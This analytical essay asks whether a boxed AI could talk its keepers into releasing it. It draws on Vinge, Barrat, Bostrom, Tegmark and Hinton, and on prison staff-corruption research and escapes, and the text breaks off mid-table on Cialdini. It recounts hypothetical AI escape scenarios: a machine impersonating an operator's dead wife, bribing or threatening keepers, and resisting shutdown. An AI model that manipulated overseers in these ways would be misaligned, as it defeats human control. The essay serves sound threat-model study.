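# Could a confined AI manipulate its keepers as prisoners manipulate guards?

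## What is being compared, and where did the comparison come from?

AI confinement, or boxing, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its developers control. The developers might keep the system on a computer with no network connection, give it no machinery to operate, and let it only exchange text with a few employees. Confinement is attractive because it would let them ask a very capable system for help before they knew whether to trust it.

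The claim in dispute is that a confined AI could get out just by talking. Somebody has to read what it writes, and somebody can plug in a network cable or carry a file out of the building, so its confinement depends on people as well as physical barriers. If the AI can get one of those people to let it out, the barriers won't stop it, however strong they are.

People who claim that a confined AI could manipulate its keepers often compare it to a prisoner. A prisoner has little money, no formal power and few ways to act except through other people, yet some prisoners have got staff to help them. "Keepers" here means everyone whose actions maintain the confinement. In a prison, they are guards, civilian workers and managers; for an AI, they are mostly the developer's employees.

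### Terms

Social engineering is a term from computer security. It means getting a person to do or reveal something that lets an attacker past a security barrier. A prisoner who telephones the gate office, poses as a contractor and talks the clerk into unlocking a delivery door has done it. (This example and the four below are invented.)

That term describes a result, and four others describe the means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google DeepMind, offers a usable way to separate the four. It starts from persuasion, the widest category, which is influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. A prisoner who tells an officer that the workshop ventilator has failed, and asks him to open the door, is persuading him. The officer can check the ventilator, and if it is running, the request fails.

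Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's reasoning. For example, a prisoner might spend months telling a lonely officer that she is the only one on the wing who treats prisoners as people, then ask her for a small favour at the end of a double shift. Everything he told her could be true. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief, as when a prisoner begs to use an officer's phone by falsely claiming that his mother is dying. Coercion, by contrast, gets compliance by threat or by removing the target's acceptable options, as when a prisoner who knows that an officer once smuggled in tobacco threatens to get the officer fired unless he smuggles in a phone.

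Social engineering is about the result, so a captive could in principle get the door opened with true statements and decent arguments. A captive can also try hard to manipulate someone and fail. Akbulut and colleagues measure the attempt and the effect separately, as propensity (the frequency of manipulative cues) and efficacy (the resulting change in people's beliefs or behaviour). In experiments with 10,101 participants, they found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

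### From slow masters to candy

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the comparison in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) to argue against Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their output. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being shut in their own house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that a captive could, over some years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

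This captive is no cleverer than the reader, but it has far more time to think. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* gives AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's calculation that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds, so five years of planning would take it about two and a half minutes. Vinge called a mind that is only faster "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from one that is better in kind, since a dog's mind run at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

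The advice matters as much as the speed because the masters free the captive themselves, by acting on a suggestion that looks good to them. In a differently worded version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the captive finds "a way to escape", with no mention of the masters' role.

Twenty years later, the film-maker James Barrat made the captive cleverer as well as faster. *Our Final Invention* (Barrat, 2013) opens with an AI whose makers disconnect it from every network as it improves itself, and which becomes a thousand times more intelligent than any human. Barrat asks readers to imagine waking up "in a prison guarded by mice" they can talk to. He mostly adds a list of ways the captive could persuade its guards. It can promise cheese, money and longer life. It can argue that the mice's error-prone brains ought not to handle dangerous technologies unaided. Or it can offer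 protection from the cats, which stand for a rival nation that is probably building its own machine. That last offer doesn't require charm, and it might work best on a keeper who is thinking hard about the competition.

Barrat also makes an explicit link to social engineering, whose history the captive could study. It could also run copies of itself to rehearse hundreds of rounds of the escape. Barrat expects it to rank every strategy, including extreme friendliness, threats and playing dead, and use them all as fast as it can. The humans, meanwhile, "have to lose just once". If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of escape and three hundred give 95%. These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent, and they may not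 be, since keepers who catch one attempt may tighten the rules or end the experiment. Barrat partly concedes this when he has the captive take care not to scare the humans into unplugging it. He is also uneasy about his own comparison, because he thinks people treat the AI as a person only for lack of experience bargaining with anything nonbiological.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom needed neither mice nor a cell. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that would matter strategically to an AI, and social manipulation is one of them. It consists of psychological modelling, manipulation and rhetoric, and its uses include recruiting human supporters, swaying governments and getting a boxed AI's "gatekeepers" to let it out. (Gatekeeper is also the name of a part in the AI-box game, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing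 it.)

Bostrom treats manipulation as a skill a machine could acquire. An AI that was poor at it could first raise its general intelligence and then use that to improve. His AI also hides how capable it has become and acts docile until it is ready. It would probably need only "a single pair of helping human hands". In a scenario of Yudkowsky's that Bostrom retells, the machine has to find one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool, and Bostrom observes that people display the necessary skills every day. The keepers can't simply stop listening, because a completely isolated system would be of hardly any use to them. Bostrom concludes that "human beings are not secure systems", especially against a superintelligent schemer.

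The physicist Max Tegmark returns to the prison comparison in *Life 3.0* (2017). He supposes that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and that a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. They veto anything that looks like an escape risk. They will not let you out to show them how to plant food, and you cannot write them instructions until you have taught them to read. Tegmark bets that you would try to break out even though you share the children's goal, because they are slowing the work down and you could do it much better from outside. You might persuade a small guard that your release would be better for everyone, or ask for a fishing rod "for teaching them how to fish" and use it to hook the keys. Barrat had already derived the wish to leave from the machine's goals, which it could pursue better with more resources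 and could not pursue at all if someone turned it off, but his machine has no built-in friendliness towards its makers. Tegmark's main addition is a captive that wants to leave even though it shares its keepers' goal.

Tegmark then tells the same story with an AI as the prisoner. A fictional team, the Omegas, keeps an AI called Prometheus off the internet. Prometheus works out from typing habits and spelling mistakes which of its operators is Steve, a junior member who works nights and whose wife has recently died in a traffic accident. It builds a likeness of her from videos, social media posts and the books she wrote, and one night she appears on his screen and asks him to type "yes" if he is there. The team's rules forbid telling the machine anything about themselves, but Prometheus has never asked for anything improper before and the team has relaxed, so Steve types it. The likeness tells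 him that she is terrified his colleagues will find out and delete her, and that she would love to see his face, so he switches on the camera. The next night he brings in his wife's old laptop and connects it to help her recover her memories, and Prometheus escapes through it.

Steve knows he is breaking rules, but he never decides to release the machine. He is an unwitting helper in its escape, and the laptop plays the same role as the fishing rod. The story adds two things to the mice example. The machine chooses a particular victim, for his grief and for how much it could learn about his wife, and it makes a series of requests that each seem harmless at the time. Tegmark concedes that the Omegas could have required two people at the terminal, recorded every session and allowed only typed text. He doubts that these measures would be enough, because a machine able to offer people so much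 of what they crave might win over the whole group.

The most recent well-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI. In a speech in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that AI could control humans as easily as an adult gets a 3-year-old to do something by promising candy (reported in Shibu, 2025). His comparison involves no confinement, only a gap between the two minds and a bribe that costs the adult almost nothing.

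Hinton has also explained where the skill would come from. He told *60 Minutes* that AI systems will be very good at convincing people because they will have learned from every novel ever written and everything by Machiavelli (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*). He was describing a machine that wants to stop people from switching it off, so it may ask its keepers to leave it running rather than to let it go. His view of the motive is close to Tegmark's. In Las Vegas, he predicted that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He said in remarks published by MIT Sloan that they would seek control because it helps with achieving other goals.

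### The argument in steps

All the prisons in these images are imaginary, and in each of them the captive far outclasses the keeper, in speed if in nothing else. Real prisons are the other way about. They offer real cases, but the prisoner and the officer are both adult humans, with no such gap between them. The argument from prisons to machines has to join the two, and it goes roughly like this:

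1. Human captives sometimes manipulate their keepers into helping them.
2. The skill they use is one that greater intelligence improves.
3. A confined machine's situation is like a prisoner's in the ways that matter.
4. So a captive much more capable than a human prisoner would succeed more often.

A few well-documented cases are enough for step 1, because "sometimes" is easy to establish. It would be more useful to know how many prisoners try, how many staff give way, and what the staff who refused did differently. Fraudsters who talk their way past receptionists and help desks are also relevant because, although they are not captives, they too have to persuade a person to let them through.

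Step 2 depends on which abilities manipulation requires. To manipulate an officer, a prisoner needs some understanding of what she wants and fears, and may also need patience, a likeable manner and many hours in her company. Intelligence might help with some of these and do little for others. Research on whether more intelligent people manipulate more successfully would help answer this, as would experiments on whether more capable AI models change more minds than weaker ones, and whether the gains level off. Given what Akbulut and colleagues found, those experiments would have to measure how many minds changed rather than the number of manipulative sentences. The same evidence would help show whether the comparison to an adult and a child fairly represents the gap.

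Step 3 contains the most claims, because it requires a list of the ways that matter. At a minimum, the captive must want something its keepers are withholding, have enough contact with them to influence them, and have something to offer or threaten. The keepers must be able to grant what it wants. Barrat, Tegmark and Hinton argue from the nature of goals that an AI would want such a thing. Tests of what AI systems do when someone is about to replace them or shut them down would be better evidence. The other conditions depend on ordinary facts about AI companies: who talks to the system and for how long, who else is watching, and how much one employee can unlock alone.

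Step 4 holds other things equal, above all the keepers' defences, so evidence about how well those defences work bears on it directly. So do records of AI systems that have swayed or pressured their overseers. AI-box games are less direct evidence because a human plays the captive. The conclusion is also weaker than what Vinge and Barrat believe, because an AI could succeed more often than a human prisoner and still succeed rarely. If one in a thousand approaches by a human prisoner succeeds, a captive ten times as likely to succeed would still fail 99 times in 100. Whether its keepers could accept that risk would depend on how many approaches they let it make.

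## How do prisoners get staff to help them?

Prisoners get much of their help from staff without trickery. An officer can't manage a large number of prisoners unless most of them cooperate, so he overlooks some rule-breaking. Prisoners who want larger favors can build on this leniency.

### How authority wears away

The American sociologist Gresham Sykes studied a maximum-security state prison in New Jersey that held about 1,100 men. *La corrupción de la autoridad y la rehabilitación* (Sykes, 1956), the Spanish translation of "The Corruption of Authority and Rehabilitation", describes how guards often failed to report offences, passed on forbidden information, skipped elementary security checks and joined prisoners in criticising senior officers. Sykes blamed friendship, reciprocity and default. He thought bribes were rarely the cause, because prisoners seldom needed them.

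Friendships between guards and prisoners grow out of daily contact. A cellblock guard spends his shift among the men he controls, with no office to withdraw to and nobody to give the unpopular orders for him. The prisoners ridicule him if he is stand-offish and sympathise when he complains about his superiors, whose orders often seem arbitrary to both sides. He may not think of all of them as criminals. Sykes mentions the bookmaker, the man in prison for deserting his wife, and the prisoner who protests his innocence so loudly that the guard believes him. A badly paid guard might also be flattered to know a famous swindler.

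Reciprocity comes from the way managers judge guards. A noisy, dirty block reflects badly on the guard in charge and can cost him a raise or a promotion. He is one man against hundreds, so he can't rely on force, and if he keeps calling for help he becomes a nuisance to managers who are short of staff. Threats don't work well either, because the prisoners are already punished almost as much as society allows. That leaves rewards, and he has few to give. Sykes (1998), in *Society of Captives*, a reprinted chapter of his 1958 book, concluded that one of the most meaningful is to ignore certain offences. The prisoners' goodwill can also protect the guard if he is taken hostage in a riot. Sykes heard about this fear from the guards' wives, though the guards themselves hardly mentioned it.

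Sykes used "default" to mean that the guard stops doing parts of his own job. Out of laziness, indifference or naivety, he lets prisoners he has come to trust write the reports, check the cells during the count, and lock and unlock the doors.

Guards lose authority more easily than they regain it. A new guard who takes over a lax block has to stand up to prisoners who see its customs as their right. A guard who stopped enforcing the rules himself, and then tries to start again, may learn that prisoners are ready to send his superiors an anonymous note about his past lapses. This is coercion, but nobody had to plan it, because the guard gave prisoners something to report by being easygoing.

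Sykes had studied one prison, and he wrote that nobody knew how far the corruption of authority extended. In the 1980s Lombardo challenged him with statistics from Auburn prison in New York. Glaser and Fry (1987), in *Corruption of Prison Staff in Inmate Discipline*, replied that Lombardo's data were the wrong kind for the question. They cited a survey of a federal prison in Fort Worth that had confirmed Sykes's conclusion, and added their own research in three California prisons, which supported reciprocity and default as causes. Sykes's account has therefore held up reasonably well, though the evidence comes from a handful of American prisons.

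The New Jersey case complicates arguments from prisons to AI. The guards there made concessions mainly because of what their job required of them, and a prisoner of average ability benefited as much as a brilliant one. If an AI's keepers depend on its cooperation to get their own work done, they may come under similar pressure however clever it is. Otherwise, the AI is unlikely to win concessions this way.

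### The set-up

Corrections trainers describe a much more deliberate process, the "set-up", in which prisoners gradually draw a staff member into breaking rules. A well-known version appears in *Games Criminals Play*, a 1981 book by Allen and Bosta. Academic researchers have also built on the book, including Dial and Worley in *Crossing the Line* (2008).

Topham (1999), in *Sting*, an article in a trade magazine for prison managers, divides the set-up into 14 steps. Prisoners begin by watching the staff, choosing a victim and testing what that person will let pass. Then they work on the relationship, with eight "tools":

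- a feeling of togetherness
- sympathy
- a plea for help
- talk of "we" against "they"
- an offer of protection
- an allusion to sex
- touching
- rumours

Once the last three steps begin, the employee can no longer back out without consequences. The prisoners present a "shopping list" of contraband and perhaps sexual favours, they apply a "lever" to force the employee to agree, and in the "sting" the employee either complies or suffers the consequences. The first 11 steps break no law and involve only minor infractions by the prisoners. Topham thinks this is why colleagues and supervisors can see a set-up without recognising it. He estimates that a set-up takes about 19 months on average.

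*Professional Boundaries in Corrections* (Cooke, Hall and colleagues, 2019), a review by five psychiatrists, relays a similar account from several anonymous prisoners. They called it "downing a duck", where a duck is an employee whom a prisoner can manipulate. The prisoner looks for an officer who overlooks small violations, then asks for something trivial, such as a pen and paper. He asks for the officer's advice and acts impressed by it. Other prisoners may stage a fight so that he can step in to protect the officer. The requests grow, and if the officer balks, the prisoner points out that the officer would lose his livelihood if someone reported the earlier favours.

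Cooke and colleagues also summarise research by Salter on offenders who had each seduced several members of staff. These prisoners pretended not to be interested in staff conversations while listening for signs of trouble, such as a failing relationship, debts or drug use. They often gave the officer something first, to create an obligation. They had much less to fear from discovery than the officer did, since an affair could end the officer's career but raised the prisoner's standing with other prisoners.

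That difference in what each side stands to lose gives the prisoner leverage. A pen is worth almost nothing, and handing one over endangers nobody. But once the officer has hidden the favour from his managers, the prisoner has something to use against him, and each further favour adds to it. The prisoner needs persuasion only for the first breach or two. After that he can rely on coercion, which doesn't require much skill. The earlier persuasion needn't involve many lies either. The staged fight is deception, but the officer's troubles at home are usually real, and some of the prisoner's sympathy may be too.

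All this is practitioners' lore, with little evidence behind it. Topham's abstract doesn't give the number of cases behind the 19-month figure, and it isn't obvious how anyone could measure it, since a process that begins with a prisoner quietly watching has no visible start. The anonymous prisoners and Salter's seducers were describing their successes and may have exaggerated them. Employees who have lost their jobs have reason to prefer a story in which experts trapped them. Some of the training material is weaker still. Corrections1, a website for prison staff, warns officers that prisoners "often" copy their posture and tone using techniques from neurolinguistic programming, a theory of communication that has done badly in psychologists' tests. People do like those who resemble them, but that is no reason to think prisoners have studied the theory.

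The individual moves are plausible and appear in court cases, but the trainers haven't shown that prisoners usually follow the whole sequence or that it usually works.

### What researchers have counted

Academic research on the subject is scarce. The doctoral thesis *Prison Staff Wrongdoing* (Frow-Jones, 2024) cites a worldwide review that found 20 peer-reviewed articles from 2001 to 2022 on boundary violations by prison staff. A comparable search on police misconduct found 361. Staff commit a boundary violation when they breach the professional distance they must keep from prisoners. Violations range from sharing a meal to having a sexual relationship.

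The biggest collection of cases comes from Texas, where Marquart and colleagues (2001) reviewed the personnel files of 508 state prison security employees disciplined between 1995 and 1998 for breaking a rule against personal relationships with prisoners or their families. According to *Violating Professional Ethics*, an essay on attraction between staff and prisoners, 77% of the cases involved female officers and male prisoners. Typically, a romance developed over weeks and months, faster than Topham's 19 months, though personnel files probably leave out the early stages. Most violations happened in the employee's first three years on the job.

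The Texas researchers called the most common kind of employee "lovesick". They acknowledged that some of these women broke the rules because a prisoner manipulated them and others did so by their own choice, so not all of the 508 cases were successful manipulations. Cooke and colleagues add that an employee may feel sorry for a prisoner and break a rule to rescue him, may be naive about what the job forbids, or may be exploiting the prisoner.

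The prisoners' side of the story comes mostly from 32 men. Worley, Marquart and Mullings (2003), in *Prison guard predators*, interviewed 32 prisoners whom the authorities had investigated for relationships with security officers, and sorted them into three types. Cooke and colleagues describe the types:

| Type | What he wants | How he goes about it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbreaker | A relationship | Courtship, with a "game" of touching that tests the officer's limits |
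| Hell-raiser | Notoriety, and embarrassment for the prison's managers | An affair that he enjoys other people knowing about |
| Exploiter | Contraband and standing in the prison economy | Gifts and favours to a vulnerable employee, then blackmail for accepting them |

Only the exploiter fits the set-up that trainers describe. The interviewers also concluded that prisoners are very persistent in trying to start such relationships. Persistence improves their odds, since a prisoner whom one officer rebuffs can usually try another. *Preventing Fatal Attractions* (Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen, 2010) also reports interviews with 32 prisoners who had crossed boundaries with staff. These may well be the same 32, so it would be unwise to count the two papers as independent evidence. Either way, the men had all got far enough with an officer to attract an investigation, so the sample leaves out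 prisoners who tried and got nowhere.

Dial and Worley collected self-reports from 367 male prisoners in a southern state and compared those who had crossed a boundary with a female employee with those who hadn't. Friendship was by far the most common breach, at 85%, and a collect call to an officer was the rarest, at 3%. Seventy per cent said that female officers had discussed personal problems with them. Boundary violators were more likely to behave in manipulative or intimidating ways. They were also more likely to believe that the officers flirted with them and wanted their attention, though a man who has had an affair with an officer has a motive to believe that.

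Men who had served more than six years were also significantly more likely to have crossed a boundary, as were men in minimum custody, where the rules keep less distance between prisoners and staff. Similarly, the federal prison employees who had the most contact with prisoners attracted the most allegations of sexual abuse, according to US Justice Department figures published in 2009 and summarised by Cooke and colleagues. The rates per head were highest in food services, recreation, and education or vocational training. These are allegations, not findings, but the pattern is what Sykes would have predicted. Access and time seem to matter a good deal, but nobody in this literature measured whether the prisoner's intelligence also matters.

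### When the employee is the predator

In the set-up, the prisoner is always the manipulator. *Staff Sexual Misconduct* (Beck, 2015), a statistician's study of US national surveys of people in custody, argues that research has relied too heavily on this picture. Beck found a high level of staff misconduct that involved abuse of power, trading in favours, and offers of protection, alcohol and drugs, and argued that some staff are predators rather than "simple victims of manipulative inmates". As Beck acknowledges, the surveys couldn't establish motives, so they don't show what share of cases involved manipulative prisoners and what share involved predatory staff. In some cases, though, there is little doubt that staff were the predators. In 2021 a British court sentenced David Whitfield, a former officer at Low Newton prison, to six years for demanding sexual favours from 12 vulnerable women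 there.

Because of the imbalance of power between staff and prisoners, a prisoner's consent is never a defence for the employee under US federal law, even where the prisoner made the first move. The rule concerns legal responsibility, but it also shows how far the ordinary relationship differs from the one in Barrat's story of mice guarding a human. The officer controls much of the prisoner's daily life and can use that control for private ends.

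Other employees help prisoners for money. Cooke and colleagues describe the case of Tavon White, a gang leader in the Baltimore City Detention Center, who got four officers pregnant and boasted, "This is my jail." His gang made about $16,000 a month from contraband such as phones and drugs. According to the charging documents, the gang bribed officers to smuggle, and officers also obstructed investigations and helped arrange attacks on other prisoners. Sykes thought that prisoners rarely needed bribes, which may be true for small indulgences but not for a steady supply of phones.

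Frow-Jones found a similar mixture in her survey and interviews at two men's prisons in England and Wales. She divides staff offenders into the predatory, the disillusioned and the unintentional, and rejects the idea that only people looking to make money do wrong. Her respondents felt undervalued by managers and the public, which presumably makes a prisoner's appreciation more welcome.

It may not matter much to a captive who wants out whether the employee who helps is gullible, greedy or resentful. Bostrom's boxed AI needs help from only one person, who could be any of these. But the difference matters a lot to anyone using prisons to estimate how easily captives manipulate keepers, because a count of compromised staff includes many whom nobody manipulated.

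### Clinton, 2015

Two employees helped Richard Matt and David Sweat escape from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. One helped knowingly, while the other denied knowing what he was doing. New York's inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, investigated the escape, and her staff questioned more than 170 witnesses, according to Courthouse News. WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) noted that the witnesses included Sweat and the two employees, so parts of the account come from people who had reasons to slant it.

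Joyce Mitchell, a civilian, worked in the prison's tailor shop. In testimony that Cooke and colleagues quote, she recalled that Matt, a convicted murderer, began flirting with her and "made me feel special". He began asking for favours, and her willingness to break rules for him laid the foundation for the escape nine months later. Their relationship became sexual. She also exchanged notes with Sweat, another convicted murderer, who told investigators that he wrote his only to "placate her". She testified that the two men "zoned in on my unhappiness" until she was caught up in a fantasy of a different life. She brought in tools and agreed to pick them up in her car.

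The early part of Mitchell's case follows the set-up closely, including the choice of an unhappy employee and the small favours that came first, but the end differs. Cooke and colleagues describe Mitchell as apparently a willing participant at the time of the escape. On their account, she helped because she hoped for a new life, whereas the employee in Topham's version is blackmailed.

Gene Palmer, a veteran guard, carried the prisoners frozen meat in which Mitchell had hidden tools, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-Profile Escape*. He said he did not know what was inside. The inspector general called Mitchell's conduct "willful" and "criminal", and Palmer's actions "reckless" (WTSP, 2016). Palmer pleaded guilty to promoting contraband and official misconduct, and received six months in jail and a $5,000 fine. If Palmer's denial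 was true, he resembles Steve in Tegmark's story, who connects his dead wife's laptop for the machine. Both men did a favour they should have refused, without understanding its purpose.

Neither helper could have done much if other staff had been doing their jobs. Officers at the front gate failed to search employees' bags. Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell, working in the tunnels under the prison, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general’s report blasts* (2016). Guards who should have been making night rounds read books or did crossword puzzles instead and falsified the records, according to a New York Times passage that the blogger dshapiro44 reproduces. Staff were also supposed to inspect the tunnels regularly but didn't. Matt and Sweat found more tools in the tunnels, cut through a large steam pipe and came up through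 a manhole outside the wall.

Sweat had to go unnoticed every night, so the guards needed to catch him only once. This is the reverse of Barrat's point that the keepers "have to lose just once". If a night's checks have probability q of catching an absent prisoner, and the nights are independent, the chance of 85 absences going unnoticed is (1 − q)⁸⁵. That is about 43% at q = 1% and only about 1% at q = 5%. So even very poor checks would probably have caught him if they failed at random. At Clinton they failed every night because the guards had stopped making them. When an escape takes one decisive act, such as opening a door, the keepers don't get these repeated chances to catch it.

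Mitchell never turned up with the car. The two men set off on foot, and police killed Matt and captured Sweat after a three-week manhunt. Even a committed helper can fail at the last step, after months of manipulation.

Two years later, the early stages of this happened again. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) describes how Denise Prell, another civilian in Clinton's tailor shop, kissed a prisoner and exchanged love letters with him between May and September 2017. She smuggled in beef jerky, candy and cash, and used a false name and a prepaid phone to avoid discovery. She did this even though she must have known Mitchell's story better than most people, because the corrections department had picked her to advise the actress playing Mitchell in a television series.

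This time an officer noticed that she was acting strangely in the shop. Investigators followed up, police arrested her, and she pleaded guilty to 23 counts of official misconduct and one of sexual abuse. There is no sign that the prisoner was planning to escape. But Matt and Mitchell's relationship might have looked much the same when it involved only small favors like beer and sandwiches, and the outcomes differed partly because one colleague was paying attention.

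### Whitemoor, 1994

On 9 September 1994, five IRA prisoners and an armed robber broke out of the Special Secure Unit at Whitemoor, a high-security prison in Cambridgeshire. Staff believed the unit, a prison within the prison, was escape-proof. The prisoners had two guns, and they shot and wounded an officer. No romance between staff and prisoners seems to have been involved. Sir John Woodcock, a former chief inspector of constabulary, led the inquiry, and the government laid his *Report of the enquiry into the escape of six prisoners* (1994) before Parliament that December.

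Woodcock called what had happened to the staff "conditioning". *IRA escape a `disaster waiting to happen'* (Mills, 1994) quotes passages in which he traced it to a combination of causes. Managers avoided confrontation because they feared a riot like the one at Strangeways prison in Manchester. The prisoners kept pushing back the limits of what they could do, and each concession made the next one easier to get. Leadership was weak, and officers were afraid of the men in the unit, who had the connections to carry out a threat.

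The prisoners hung curtains, which hid them while they made their escape gear. They had too much property for officers to search properly, and one man had 300 items in 23 boxes. According to a review of the inquiry in the London Review of Books, officers shopped for the prisoners, travelling up to 25 miles to collect special food orders, and one prisoner who found his new potatoes too small threw them in the officer's face. After a female visitor complained, the authorities suspended rub-down searches of visitors and took 17 months to resolve the matter. Woodcock called the suspension a victory for the prisoners' power. He also thought it gave staff the impression that security was unimportant, and that this may have done more harm than the missing searches. *Officers played Scrabble as prisoners fled*, in The Independent, reports his conclusion that the string of concessions left officers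 feeling it wasn't worth confronting abuses.

Sykes would have recognised nearly all of this, including the fear of riots. The Whitemoor case adds unspoken intimidation. The officers knew that the IRA had been prepared to attack the homes and families of prison staff in Northern Ireland, and Woodcock observed that such men didn't need to make overt threats. The case also shows prisoners influencing people well above the guards. Managers approved the concessions and a minister knew about the searches, so an officer who objected would have been objecting to policy.

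Woodcock never established how the guns got in, or the Semtex explosive that searchers found later. An employee or a visitor may have brought them in, and an employee could have done so unknowingly. Whitemoor is therefore good evidence that captives can wear down a whole staff, but it doesn't show whether they got a particular officer to smuggle a gun. The home secretary told Parliament that a separate disciplinary investigation had found serious shortcomings in performance but recommended no charges against any individual (Hansard, 1995). Officers and police caught all six escapees within about two hours.

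### The attempts nobody records

Clinton and Whitemoor are famous because the prisoners got out. When an officer refuses a prisoner's request, there is at most a line in a logbook, not an inspector general's investigation with 170 interviews. Prell's case made the news only because it resembled Mitchell's. Anyone who learns about prisons from escapes will therefore overestimate how often manipulation works and hear too little about employees who resisted it.

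The available counts don't solve this problem. The 508 Texas employees average 127 a year in one state system. Frow-Jones recounts a leaked 2006 police report, which estimated that there were at least 1,000 corrupt prison staff in England and Wales and more than 500 inappropriate relationships. That estimate covers every kind of corruption. Neither country's figures include failed approaches.

The number of employees disciplined each year is roughly the number of approaches prisoners make, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that the authorities detect. If the authorities detect half of all successes, the Texas figure of 127 implies 254 successes a year. Prisoners would have made 2,540 approaches if one in ten succeeded, or 254,000 if one in a thousand did. The personnel files would look the same in both cases. The calculation also assumes that a prisoner started every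 case, so it overstates prisoners' success if employees started some of the cases.

The share that comes to light is just as uncertain, but the error is in the opposite direction. Frow-Jones found that staff didn't report wrongdoing because they feared retaliation from colleagues and believed nothing would happen. Cooke and colleagues describe how prisoners tried to report a federal officer, Nancy Gonzalez, for her relationship with another prisoner. Officers who had also had relationships with her blocked the reports, and the prisoners who made them suffered for it. A prisoner's success in getting staff to help can therefore stay hidden for years, and most failed attempts are never recorded.

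Most of the successes also fall far short of an escape. Prisoners in these studies mainly got friendship, sex, phones and drugs from staff, and some prisoners escape without an inside accomplice by using a forged release order. Nobody appears to have measured how often prisoners succeed when they seriously try to recruit an employee for an escape, which is the number that would help most in judging a confined AI's chances.

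## How do strangers talk their way past people who guard things?

A set-up takes months, and by the end the employee knows that he is breaking the rules. A stranger needs a quicker method, usually a pretext, which is a false identity or story that makes a request look routine. The employee opens the gate or resets the password because he thinks his job requires it, without ever deciding to break a rule.

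Some of the ordinary protections against corruption are much weaker when a guard is deceived. Fear of prosecution might have stopped Joyce Mitchell, who knew she was smuggling tools into Clinton, but it can't stop someone who believes he is doing what he should. Loyalty doesn't help much either, because an officer who would never take a bribe may be the quickest to act on what looks like a court order.

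### Neil Moore's bail

In March 2014 Neil Moore was in Wandsworth prison in London, awaiting trial for fraud. He had posed as bank staff and tricked large organisations out of £1,819,000. Sometimes he answered a victim's call in a man's voice, pretended to transfer it to a colleague and carried on in a woman's voice, according to Zeus News' *Wandsworth Prison escapee Neil Moore faked bail email*. He was so convincing that police charged his partner too, though prosecutors later dropped the case against her.

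Moore used an illicit mobile phone to register a web domain that closely resembled the court service's. The Ilford Recorder reported that he registered it in the name of the detective investigating him and gave the address and telephone number of the Royal Courts of Justice. He then posed as a senior court clerk and emailed the prison's custody inbox to say that Moore had been granted bail. Staff released him on 10 March. The clerk supposedly worked at "Southwalk Crown Court", a misspelling of Southwark that Gander (2015), in *Neil Moore*, takes to be deliberate.

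Nobody at the prison noticed anything wrong until Moore's solicitors came to see him three days later. He gave himself up soon afterwards, pleaded guilty, and got seven years for the frauds and the escape together.

A court decides who gets bail and tells the prison officers, so Moore didn't need to persuade anyone at Wandsworth that he deserved to go free. He only had to make them think a court had already granted him bail. Barrat's captive argues with the mice about whether to release it, so the mice have a chance to say no, which Moore's jailers never had.

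The judge called the escape "potentially more of a threat to the integrity of the prison system" than brute force would have been. He may have been thinking that prisons routinely release people on written instructions and can't treat each one as a probable forgery. The prosecutor attributed the escape to the expertise Moore had developed. Impersonating officials was Moore's trade, so perhaps few other prisoners could have managed it.

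### Forged orders in Florida

A case from the previous year suggests that the trick doesn't need such a specialist. Joseph Jenkins and Charles Walker were serving life sentences for murder at the Franklin Correctional Institution in Florida when the Orange County clerk of courts received forged papers. These included motions, supposedly from a prosecutor, to correct the men's "illegal" sentences, and orders granting the motions in the name of the chief circuit judge, Belvin Perry. The clerk's office apparently processed them along with its other paperwork, according to ABA Journal's *Prison releases 2 convicted murderers after forged court documents reduce their sentences*.

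The clerk then sent the papers to the prison system, according to FDLE, the state's law enforcement department. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that guards put one man on a bus and opened the gates for the other to ride away with his family. Jenkins left on 27 September 2013 and Walker on 8 October. Officers caught both men at a motel on 19 October.

Moore's email came from a false address, which a careful reader could have spotted. The Florida papers were also false, but they reached the prison from a real court office. If a guard had rung the clerk to ask whether the office had sent them, the clerk could truthfully have said yes. Only someone who asked the judge would have learned that they were false. According to Law Officer, Perry said that several red flags should have attracted attention, and he later ordered clerks to confirm any change of sentence with the judge's office.

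WFTV, a local television station, found in Jenkins's case file that someone had already filed a forged motion and order for him in 2011, with a different judge's signature. When nothing happened, Jenkins wrote to the clerk from prison and enclosed copies, but that failed too. In 2013 someone tried again with Perry's signature, and the prison released him that September. The same trick had failed at least twice, but nobody used those failures to prevent the next attempt. Barrat's claim that keepers "have to lose just once" fits this case better than it fits Clinton.

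Other prisoners had the same idea. WFSU's *FDLE: Escapes Using Forged Documents Not An Isolated Event* (2013) called the case at least the seventh of its kind in four years. ABA Journal's *7 prisoners may have used phony court papers in escape attempts* reports only that seven people were suspected of trying it since 2009, and some of those attempts may have failed. Five of the seven had spent time at Franklin. They may have learned the method from one another, in which case most of them didn't need to be especially clever.

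### Why people go along

The usual psychological explanation comes from Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, first published in the 1980s. He identified six principles that lead people to comply with requests, and later added a seventh, unity. Each gives the target a reason to agree without examining the request.

| Principle | What it does to the target's judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
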